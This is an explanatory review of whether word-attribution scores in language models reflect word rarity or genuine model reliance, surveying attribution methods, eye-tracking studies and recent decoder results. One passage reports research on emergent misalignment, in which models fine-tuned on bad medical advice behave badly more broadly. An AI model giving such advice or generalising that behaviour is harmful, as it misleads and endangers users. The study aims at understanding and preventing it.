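# Do input attribution scores reflect word frequency or what a language model relies on?

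## What attribution scores and corpus statistics measure

Input attribution methods score each word or token by how much it mattered to a model's output. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, either a word or a piece of one. People use the scores to debug predictions and to look for bias, such as a model's reliance on words that reveal someone's sex or age. Rare words often get high scores, and it is not obvious whether this reflects their rarity or the model's reliance on them.

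In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trained a neural network to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for. The network correctly labelled "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" as a yes/no question, but the attribution scores marked "charles" as a trigger for that label. A person would have pointed to "did". "Charles" is a far less common word than "did", "more" or "than", and it has no bearing on whether a question calls for a yes or no answer.

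The high score for "Charles" may mean that the network learned from its training data that questions about people called Charles tend to be yes/no questions. Sundararajan and colleagues read it that way and called the correlation undesirable. But the scoring method may instead give large scores to uncommon words regardless of how the network uses them, and the score would look the same in either case. They acknowledge that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and the side effects of altering the data.

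### The main attribution methods

A model takes inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and produces the output we want to explain, $f(x)$, such as the probability it gives to a label or to the next word. An attribution is a list of $n$ scores, one for each input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many lists fit, because there are $n$ unknown scores and only one prediction to explain, and that "importance" has no rigorous definition that would identify one list as correct. The methods below differ in how they choose a list.

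A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of perhaps hundreds or thousands of numbers, and gradient methods score each of those numbers separately. To get one score per token, the analyst has to combine these scores, usually by adding them up or by taking the length (norm) of the vector they form. Below, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$.

The cheapest score is the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the embedding:

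$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

Attribution scores computed from gradients alone are called saliency. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed saliency for three sentiment classifiers. On "I hate the movie", all three gave "hate" a high saliency. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest classifier had high saliency only on the second clause, yet it labelled the sentence very negative. It confidently labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone, so the low-saliency words in the first clause had decided the negative label.

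A gradient is a function's slope at one point, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

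Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the input itself. For an embedding this is a dot product:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

The score now has a sign, so a word can count for or against the output. It also depends directly on the length of the embedding vector. It is still zero at flat spots, such as $x=2$ in the example above.

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat spots by adding up gradients along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline $x'$, a stand-in input meant to carry no information, to the real input:

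$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the line in the example crosses the climbing stretch during its first half. The integral is therefore ½, the distance in front of it is 2, and the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds in general and has the name completeness:

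$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores add up to the total change in the output because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of slope times distance, and integrating that rate gives the total change. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they advise checking that the scores add up.

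Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores, but how that sum is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, which no word has, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* list padding tokens, mask tokens and average embeddings among the alternatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a small example to show how much the choice can matter. Let $f = x_1 x_2$ and let both inputs be 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets ½, but with (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different baselines, but this dependence means that a baseline could favour some words over others by frequency alone.

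The mathematical arguments for integrated gradients still leave the choice of baseline to the user. The 2017 paper argued that the method is the only one of its family to treat interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacement uniqueness results, each from a different set of axioms.

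Occlusion needs no gradients. The analyst removes or masks a token, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with movie reviews. For each word they measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label and averaged it over every test sentence that contained the word. The weak point is that a sentence with a hole in it may be unlike anything the model saw in training. As Wang and colleagues observe, it is then hard to say whether the output moved because an important word had gone or because the damage itself confused the model.

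LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, drops many random sets of words in place of one word at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who invented it, then fit a simple linear model to the results. Let $z$ be a copy of the text with some words missing, and $z'$ the list of ones and zeros that records which words remain. LIME looks for weights $w$ that minimise

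$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

with at most $K$ of the weights different from zero. The factor $\pi_x$ makes copies close to the original count for more; $D$ is a distance, for text usually cosine distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. A word's weight is its attribution score. It describes the model only in the neighbourhood of this one text, and only as well as a straight-line fit can.

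Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the tokens $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$ when all the tokens are added in random order. A token's Shapley value is the average change it makes when it is added. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized these values in machine learning under the name SHAP and proved that only one solution in a broad class of additive scores has a certain set of desirable properties. Exact calculation takes $2^n$ evaluations, which is impractical beyond about 20 tokens, so software estimates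 the values by sampling. The user still has to decide what the model sees in place of an absent token, which is the baseline problem again.

Two well-founded methods can also disagree. Let $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input ½ because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

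Attention weights are a different kind of thing. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, update their representation of each position by mixing in information from other positions. The share that position $i$ takes from position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the model derives from the two positions. These weights cost nothing extra and add up to 1, so it is tempting to read them as importance scores. There are two good reasons for caution. Attention is only one of the routes by which a token can influence the output, as Sundararajan and colleagues already pointed out for older networks. And by the later layers, according to the Bau Lab notes, each position holds a blend of many tokens, so a large weight on position $j$ need not mean a large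 influence of token $j$. A technique called attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers to correct for this, at the price of assuming that the blending is linear.

### Reliance, computation and faithfulness

People who hope attribution will reveal a model's "reasoning" may mean either reliance (which inputs the output depends on) or computation (what the model does with them). Attribution scores measure reliance at most. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives each input ½ for both the earlier product $x_1 x_2$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Setting either input to zero reduces the product to 0 but the average only to ½, so two different computations can receive identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

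The useful definition of reliance is causal. A model relies on an input if changing that input, while holding everything else fixed, changes the output. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute something weaker, an association relative to some reference, which becomes causal only under assumptions that people rarely state. An auditor of a language model can test reliance directly by replacing "charles" with another name, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Choosing the replacement is harder than it sounds, but the result does not depend on any attribution formula.

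An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model uses, and plausible if it convinces people or agrees with their own sense of what matters. A faithful explanation can easily be implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This explanation is implausible, but the training data support it. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

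Readers expect "masterpiece" to matter more than "the" in a review. A program that highlighted the rarest words, without using any model, would largely meet that expectation. When attribution scores look sensible, that is therefore only weak evidence that they reflect anything about the model.

### Frequency, inverse document frequency and surprisal

Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a corpus, a large collection of text. Its distribution is extremely lopsided. According to Zipf's law, which Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, gives in its simplest form, a word's frequency is inversely related to its rank:

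$$\text{frequency}_r = \frac{C}{r}$$

where $C$ depends on the text. The second most common word should occur half as often as the first, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. Real language follows the law only roughly, and strays from it at both ends. The skew is real enough, though: *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* cites a figure for English of 0.3% of distinct words making up half of all running text. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm of frequency. On the raw scale, a handful of words like "the" and "of" would dominate any correlation.

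Inverse document frequency (IDF) was developed in library science to improve document search. Indexers had judged a term's specificity by its meaning, so that "cocoa" is more specific than "beverage". Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed judging it by the term's use instead. A term that occurs in most documents is no help in telling them apart, however precise its meaning. In one of her test collections, the stem "flow-" occurred in 144 of the 200 documents. She proposed giving each term a weight that falls by one each time the number of documents containing it roughly doubles. In that collection, a term found in 90 documents has weight 2, and a term found in 3 has weight 7.

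The version now in use drops the rounding. With $N$ documents in the collection, $n_t$ of which contain term $t$,

$$\mathrm{idf}(t) = \log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

which in base 2 gives 1.2 and 6.1 for the same two terms. Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, sets out what this quantity is. The fraction $n_t/N$ estimates the probability that a randomly chosen document contains the term. Turning a fraction upside down inside a logarithm only changes the sign, so

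$$\mathrm{idf}(t) = -\log \frac{n_t}{N} \approx -\log P(\text{the document contains } t)$$

In information theory, the information content of an event is the negative log of its probability, so a less likely event has more information content. IDF is therefore the information content of the event that a given document contains the term.

IDF measures how informative it is that a document contains a given word. Robertson rightly resists treating a word with a high IDF as informative in general, because that event does not depend on the question a searcher is asking. On this reading, a rare word carries the same information whether or not it is relevant to anything. Similarly, in a classification task, a rare word may help a great deal to identify which document a review is without indicating whether the review is favourable.

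Search engines usually multiply IDF by the term's count in the document at hand. The product, TF-IDF, is high for words that are frequent here and rare elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{tfidf}(t, d) = \mathrm{tf}(t, d) \times \log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

Document frequency and word frequency are usually correlated, but a surname that appears forty times in one biography and nowhere else has a word frequency of forty and a document frequency of one. Spärck Jones thought that rare terms deserved more weight, but that searches still needed common ones. When she removed very frequent terms from the search requests, the share of relevant documents that a search could reach fell in all three of her collections, in one from 75% to 25%.

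Surprisal brings in context. It is minus the log probability of a word given what surrounds it, in practice usually what came before, and as *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* notes, any probabilistic model of language can supply the estimate:

$$\mathrm{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log P(w_t \mid C_t)$$

The surprisal of word $w_t$ in context $C_t$ is $-\log P(w_t \mid C_t)$. "Paris" is not a very common word, but it is hardly surprising after "the capital of France is", while an ordinary "the" can be very surprising in the wrong place. A language model that ignored context would estimate $P(w_t)$ from frequency alone, and its surprisal would be negative log frequency plus a constant. Rare words thus tend to have high surprisal, but finding that a score follows surprisal is different from finding that it follows frequency.

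### Why high scores and rare words might go together

If attribution scores rise with word rarity across many texts, the attribution method itself may be producing the correlation. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, so if training leaves rare words with systematically longer or shorter vectors, that difference affects the score whether or not the model uses it. A frequency artifact is a high or low score that comes from a word's frequency in this way, without the model's causal reliance on the word. Such a pattern should persist, at least in part, in a model that has learned nothing useful.

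The model may also use rarity itself, and it may well have the information to do so. In the 2016 study, Li and colleagues found that two of the fifty dimensions in GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained word embeddings, tracked word frequency, with $R^2$ values of 0.55 and 0.27. Classifiers built on GloVe relied on the first of these in almost every task, and when the researchers removed it and retrained, the classifiers relied on the second. With both removed, accuracy did not drop. The classifiers therefore relied on dimensions that carry frequency information, even though they didn't need them, and a score that reflected this reliance would be accurate.

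Another possible explanation is that the model relies on informative words, which happen to be rare. In the same study, the words with the highest occlusion scores in the best sentiment classifier were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47), "dreadful" (44) and "stillborn" (21), while "best" scored 4.9 and "love" 1.7. The rarer words are also less ambiguous. A reviewer who writes "masterpiece" is probably giving praise, while "best" also appears in a sentence advising readers to lower their expectations. Some of the gap may be noise, because a word that occurs in only a few test sentences has a less reliable average, and such averages tend to end up at the top of rankings. But on the whole, the high scores seem to reflect how informative the words are.

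A word can be informative within a dataset without being a sound basis for classification. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the newsgroup classifier, with message headers removed, selected the proper names of prolific posters. These names are uncommon in English and highly informative in that dataset, but useless outside it. A high score on one of them would correctly show that the classifier relies on a feature it shouldn't, and an auditor who dismissed the score as a frequency artifact would miss the kind of fault attribution is meant to find.

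Finally, rarity and the score may both follow some third property, such as a word's length or its position. *Using stochastic language models (SLM) to map lexical, syntactic, and phonological information* reports earlier findings that people use shorter words in less surprising situations, so longer words will tend to be more surprising. Longer words also tend to split into more tokens, which can raise their scores under a method that adds up token scores. Position could have a similar effect, because the first words of a text have little context to make them predictable, and a model may treat openings differently for other reasons. If length and position fully explain the correlation, it should disappear among words of the same length in the same position.

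These explanations are compatible. The name "charles" may have appeared in only a few training questions, all of them yes/no questions, and the all-zero baseline may have further increased its score. A first test would be to replace "charles" with a name of about the same frequency. If the yes/no probability fell, the network was relying on that particular name. If the probability did not change, the score could reflect names in general, rarity or the attribution method, or "did" may have been enough to determine the label on its own.

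## How closely attribution scores follow word frequency

The clearest measurements of how attribution scores relate to word frequency come from studies that compared the scores with eye-tracking records of human readers. People look longer at long and uncommon words and often skip short, common ones such as "the" and "has", so the researchers also compared both the scores and the eye-tracking records with word length and frequency.

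### BERT and English readers

In *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in masked words, and two lighter variants, DistilBERT and ALBERT. They masked each token of a sentence in turn and used the gradient norm to measure how strongly the model's score for the correct token responded to each token in the sentence. They then added up these values over all the predictions to get each token's importance. The totals measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to a token across the whole sentence, and do not explain a single decision, such as the label of a movie review.

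The human data were the share of each sentence's reading time that readers' eyes spent on each word. Fourteen native English speakers read an Agatha Christie novel for the GECO corpus, and 30 read sentences from movie reviews and Wikipedia for the ZuCo corpus. For each sentence, Hollenstein and Beinborn ranked the words by reading time and by saliency and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over sentences, BERT's saliency correlated with reading time at 0.54 in GECO and 0.68 in ZuCo. The correlations for the two variants were slightly lower. Those for attention weights from BERT's last layer were only 0.18 and 0.11.

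Reading time and saliency both rose with word length and fell with word frequency:

| | Frequency, within sentences | Frequency, all tokens | Length, within sentences | Length, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO, readers | −0.36 | −0.25 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| GECO, BERT | −0.48 | −0.28 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| ZuCo, readers | −0.52 | −0.36 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| ZuCo, BERT | −0.65 | −0.40 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Within sentences, BERT's saliency followed word frequency more closely than the readers' eye movements did. For the "all tokens" columns, the researchers adjusted the scores for sentence length and ranked all the corpus's tokens together. In ZuCo, BERT's correlation with frequency weakened from −0.65 within sentences to −0.40 across all tokens. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variation in the saliency ranking accounted for by frequency fell from about 42% to 16%.

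Much of the drop may be an arithmetic effect of pooling, which compares words from different sentences even when one sentence's scores are higher overall. Suppose two sentences each contain a common, a less common and a rare word, with scores of 1, 2 and 3 in one sentence and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. The correlation between score and frequency is −1 within each sentence. In the pooled ranking, the common word with a score of 4 comes above the rare word with a score of 3, and the correlation weakens to −0.48.

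Adjusting for sentence length removes only one source of such differences. Hollenstein and Beinborn also scaled the saliency values so that the highest value for each prediction was 1. When one word's value is far above the rest, the other words therefore get low scores, even if they are rare. The readers' correlations also fell, so the drop is not unique to BERT.

The within-sentence correlation is the relevant figure for an auditor who wants to know which words scored highest in one text. The pooled figure, which shows a weaker influence of frequency, is more relevant to someone who flags every word above a fixed score across thousands of texts.

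Neither figure is very informative about a single sentence. The match between BERT and the readers varied widely, with a standard deviation across sentences of about 0.39 in GECO and 0.22 in ZuCo. GECO sentences have fewer than 13 words on average, and two unrelated rankings of 13 words will have a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 nearly a third of the time.

### Four languages

Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, extended the comparison to Dutch, German and Russian. They used a separate BERT model for each language and one multilingual BERT, and took word frequencies from a collection of internet sources. Again the scores matched the readers well, with correlations of about 0.5 in Russian, Dutch and the English novel and 0.8 in German.

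The correlations with frequency were stronger than in the English study. In German they were −0.85 for the German BERT and −0.87 for the multilingual one, compared with −0.78 for human readers. In Russian they were −0.78 and −0.82, compared with −0.51 for readers. In Dutch and in the English novel, the models also followed frequency much more closely than readers did.

These figures probably depend on the texts as much as on the languages. The German readers read passages from university biology and physics textbooks, where technical terms are both long and rare, and the data cover only 89 sentences. Morger and colleagues noticed that the Dutch and English versions of the same novel gave similar results, while the two English corpora did not.

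The gap between models and readers is harder to explain by the texts, because both were given the same ones. Noise in the eye-tracking data would weaken the readers' correlations, but the Russian figures are averaged over 103 people, which should remove most of the noise. BERT's saliency therefore seems to follow word frequency partly for reasons it doesn't share with human reading.

The team also tested three scores based on attention: first-layer weights, last-layer weights, and attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much can flow back to each input token. First-layer attention and attention flow mostly matched human readers about as well as saliency did. Last-layer attention matched them poorly and was only weakly related to word length and frequency. On the whole, the scores that best matched human readers also followed length and frequency most closely.

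A regression then tested how well frequency, length and model scores predict reading times over all tokens. Frequency alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in reading times that a prediction accounts for) between 0.07 (the English novel) and 0.31 (German). Length alone gave between 0.12 (the English novel) and 0.49 (Russian), and using both was barely better than length alone. Model scores predicted reading times much better than either, and adding length to them improved the prediction further. Morger and colleagues conclude that the models may not sufficiently account for length and frequency.

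The regression is hard to interpret, though. Saliency had the lowest $R^2$ of the four scores, although it had matched readers well within sentences, and last-layer attention did much better than before. The researchers suggest that the relation between saliency and reading time is less linear. Another possible reason is that each sentence's reading times add up to 1, so a word averages 0.2 in a five-word sentence and 0.05 in a twenty-word one. Any model score on the same scale would predict part of this difference from sentence length, even if it contained no information about individual words. The regression also predicts reading times, not attribution scores, so it can't show how much of a score comes from frequency.

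### Results on newer models

BERT processes a whole sentence at once, whereas most current language models are much larger decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. We found no direct measurement of the correlation between word frequency and input attribution scores for a current large model. Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer related evidence, mostly on models with one to eight billion parameters.

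Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, computed attribution scores for next-word predictions in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. They gave the models transcripts of spoken stories, ten words at a time. In all three models, interjections had the highest average score and adpositions, such as "of" and "in", had the lowest. Nouns, proper nouns and adjectives ranged widely in between, and function words clustered near the bottom.

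This is roughly the order that frequency would produce, since "of" and "in" are among the most common words in English and most nouns are rare. Interjections are the exception. They had the highest saliency in BERT as well, even though "oh" is more common than most nouns. Hollenstein and Beinborn attribute this to interjections interrupting the flow of reading. If the same holds for a model's predictions, the high scores reflect context more than frequency. Averages by part of speech don't isolate the effect of frequency, because parts of speech also differ in length and meaning. Comparing common nouns with rare nouns would be a better test.

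In decoders, a word's attribution score depends heavily on its position. Rahimi and colleagues found that the highest-scoring words were mostly at the beginning and end of the ten-word window, with a marked drop in the middle. They also measured how much of the attribution passed through each layer of the model. In early layers, the amount differed between types of words, but in the last layer every part of speech had nearly the same average, because almost all of that layer's attribution went to the most recent word. A correlation with frequency could therefore look weak in a decoder because position accounts for so much of the variation. Comparing words in the same position would help control for this, as would averaging each word's scores over many positions, which the team did for parts of speech.

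The scores also depend on which output they explain. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) computed attribution scores for a chapter of *Harry Potter* with five models of one to two billion parameters. One set of scores explained the prediction of the next word. The other explained the predicted brain activity of people reading the chapter, which a linear model computed from the language model's internal states. For each target, they collected the top words that together made up 10% of the total attribution. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 means identical sets.

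Next-word scores favoured syntactic features, while scores for brain activity gave more weight to meaning and story content. If frequency alone determined the scores, the two sets would have been the same. Frequency could still have influenced both, because a context of several hundred words contains many rare words, and each set could favour different ones. The syntactic features were labels for part of speech and grammatical role, which nouns and verbs also have, so the next-word result doesn't contradict the low scores of function words in the other study.

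Attribution scores can also help check whether a decision depends on particular words. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal states of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to identify which relation a sentence expresses, such as parent and child. They then divided the probe's evidence among the sentence's tokens to check whether the probe relied on the mere presence of certain words. Only a small fraction of its errors fitted that explanation. The result does not show whether attribution scores follow word frequency, because a word that signals a relation can be common or rare, and the scores explain the probe's decision rather than the model's own output.

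Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, found a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, though for a different kind of score. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly elsewhere. Their scores apply to tokens in the training data, here 6,849 answers containing bad medical advice, and measure how much the training raised each token's log probability. Such a score can never exceed the token's surprisal under the original model, because a probability can't rise above 1:

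$$s_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i) \le -\log p_{\text{before}}(y_i)$$

A token that already had a probability of 90% can gain at most 0.11 in log probability, while one that had 1% can gain up to 4.6, so some correlation with surprisal is almost inevitable, whatever the model learned.

The highest-scoring tokens included many words that express unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". Their share of the top tokens was 2.4 times their usual share in a Llama model and 2.6 times in a Qwen model. To control for rarity, Masud and Parvez then compared only tokens with similar surprisal. The typical ratio was still 1.9 in Llama but fell to 1.1 in Qwen, which suggests that rarity explained most of the pattern in Qwen and much less of it in Llama.

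They also retrained smaller models, preventing them from learning from the highest-scoring 40% of tokens. In the Llama model, this cut the rate of misaligned answers from 8.6% to 0.4%, while leaving out a random 40% barely changed it. The high-scoring tokens clearly mattered for training, but they were also more surprising than the random ones, and the researchers leave a comparison with equally surprising tokens to future work.

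A language model can have a built-in tendency to give rare tokens more attention. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) isolates a term in the attention calculation that depends only on the token a head might attend to. In several heads, this term was higher for rarer tokens; its correlation with frequency was −0.68 in one head and −0.31 in another. Attention scores computed from these heads will reflect this bias, which is present before context has any effect.

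Another way to study importance is to look at what a model writes. In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to summarize each of several thousand news articles and conversations ten times, at lengths from 10 to 100 words. They measured a word's importance by the share of these summaries that included it. The models largely agreed, and models from the same family were more alike than models of the same size. Their rankings differed sharply from those of three older baselines: the words at the start of the document, the most frequent words in the document, and TextRank, a method for extracting keywords. Rankings based on summaries written by people fell between those of the models and the baselines.

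This result doesn't rule out a link between importance and rarity in large models. The frequency baseline counts how often a word occurs in the document, so it ranks words like "the" at the top. None of the baselines used frequency in a wider corpus, IDF or TF-IDF. Names and central concepts scored highest and function words lowest, as they would under IDF. The low scores of function words may also be partly due to how the team processed the text. Almost any summary contains "the", so it should score high by the definition above, and Zhou and colleagues list the handling of function words among the choices that future work could improve.

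### Why agreement with human readers is weak evidence

A match between attribution scores and human readers does not show that an attribution method works. Morger and colleagues state that such comparisons do not measure faithfulness, and Hollenstein and Beinborn conclude only that saliency could be a "cognitively more plausible" measure than attention.

The main problem is that word length and rarity can raise both reading times and attribution scores. Readers spend longer on long words because there are more letters to take in, and they skip many common words. Attribution scores can rise for reasons unrelated to reading, for example because researchers add up the scores of a long word's pieces. Reading times and scores will then agree even if the scores don't reflect what the model relies on.

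Word length could explain much of the correlation between reading time and BERT's saliency in Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021). If length were the only thing connecting the two, their correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with length, which is 0.69 × 0.65 = 0.45 for GECO and 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54 for ZuCo. The observed correlations were 0.54 and 0.68. Holding length fixed would leave correlations of about 0.17 and 0.31. These estimates don't yet account for frequency, and they are rough because the published figures are averages over sentences.

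In both corpora, the number of letters in a word matched human reading time better than BERT's saliency did. Counting letters involves no model, so a measure can match reading time better than saliency does without reflecting what a model relies on.

The agreement could still be meaningful. Long and rare words often carry more of a sentence's content, and both people and models may depend on them for that reason. Holding length fixed removes agreement that arises this way, as well as agreement due to length alone. The remaining agreement is positive, so BERT's saliency and human reading probably have something in common besides length. But that could be frequency or some other property of the words, rather than of how the model uses them.

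The match with readers also depends on the task. In *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024) gave seven models, including the decoders GPT-2 and OPT, the same tasks as the ZuCo readers, such as rating a movie from its review or identifying a relation in a Wikipedia sentence. They then computed saliency for the correct answer. Before the models were trained on the task, their saliency correlated with reading times at between 0.37 and 0.59. After training, the range was 0.42 to 0.61. On movie reviews, for instance, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.61 for the smaller BERT and from 0.40 to 0.49 for the smaller GPT-2.

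Wu and colleagues conclude that matching the task is crucial. Most of their increases were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the correlation with readers before the model had learned the task. A faithful explanation of how a model rates reviews should depend heavily on whether it has learned to rate them. Even models with random weights reached correlations between 0.04 and 0.24.

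The larger BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, were more accurate than the smaller BERT but matched readers less well. One might expect better models to match readers more closely if agreement with readers reflected good use of the text. The smaller BERT also matched accurate readers no better than inaccurate ones.

Word frequency could also confound comparisons with brain activity. Rahimi and colleagues used attribution scores to predict brain scans of people listening to stories, and improved on predictions based on the sound and rate of speech. But they did not control for word frequency or surprisal. If listeners' brains respond differently to rare or unexpected words, scores that follow rarity would help predict those responses even if the scores did not reflect what the model relies on.

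### How people read a saliency map

Most people see attribution scores displayed as a saliency map, which highlights more important words in stronger colours. Even if the scores are faithful, features of the words can distort how people interpret the map.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers coloured sentences and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. In two of the three studies, the colours were random rather than produced by a model, so any effect of a word's length or frequency on the ratings had to come from the crowdworkers.

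In the first study, 50 people gave 7,500 ratings of words in online reviews. The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They probably rose because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings. People seem to have partly rated how important they themselves found the word. One participant saw that a full stop was red but gave it only a 3, unsure why it would matter.

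A study in German, with a supposed fact-checking model, confirmed the effect of length, as did the third study, which used real integrated gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. The third study also tested bar charts, which give each word the same space regardless of its length, and found that they removed the effect.

Word frequency had a significant effect only in the third study. Integrated gradients scores, unlike random colours, may be related to frequency, so in that study the researchers had to rely on their statistical model to separate the effect of frequency from that of the scores. Jacovi and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. They reproduced the effect of length with both random and SHAP scores, but with random scores they found no sign of an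 effect of frequency (p = 0.84). So there is good evidence that word length distorts how people read these maps, but little evidence that frequency does so directly. A coloured map may still exaggerate the importance of rare words, because they tend to be longer.

The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word looks. With random scores, a strong colour on one word made people rate the next word as more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. With SHAP scores, Jacovi and colleagues found that a strong colour on the right-hand word of a phrase raised the rating of the word on its left instead. Many names and technical terms consist of several uncommon words, so a high score on one may make the others look important too.

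## How embeddings, gradients and subword pieces carry frequency into a score

Word frequency can affect a gradient-based attribution score through the token's embedding, that embedding's distance from the baseline, the gradient, and how the analyst combines the scores of a word's pieces.

### Frequency inside the model

In open models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters, a linear regression on a token's embedding typically predicts the log of the token's frequency with a correlation of about 0.9. This does not show that the models use this frequency information. The regression finds a direction in the embedding space that corresponds to frequency. Shifting the vector from which the smallest GPT-2 predicts its next token along that direction makes the model choose more common or rarer tokens, but only if the shift is very large.

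Frequency also affects how much each token contributes to attention. In each attention head, position $i$ receives a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it attends to:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head transforms it. A token with a large weight still contributes little if its transformed vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both quantities in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They ranked words from most to least common and found a correlation of 0.75 between this rank and the length of the transformed vector, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06.

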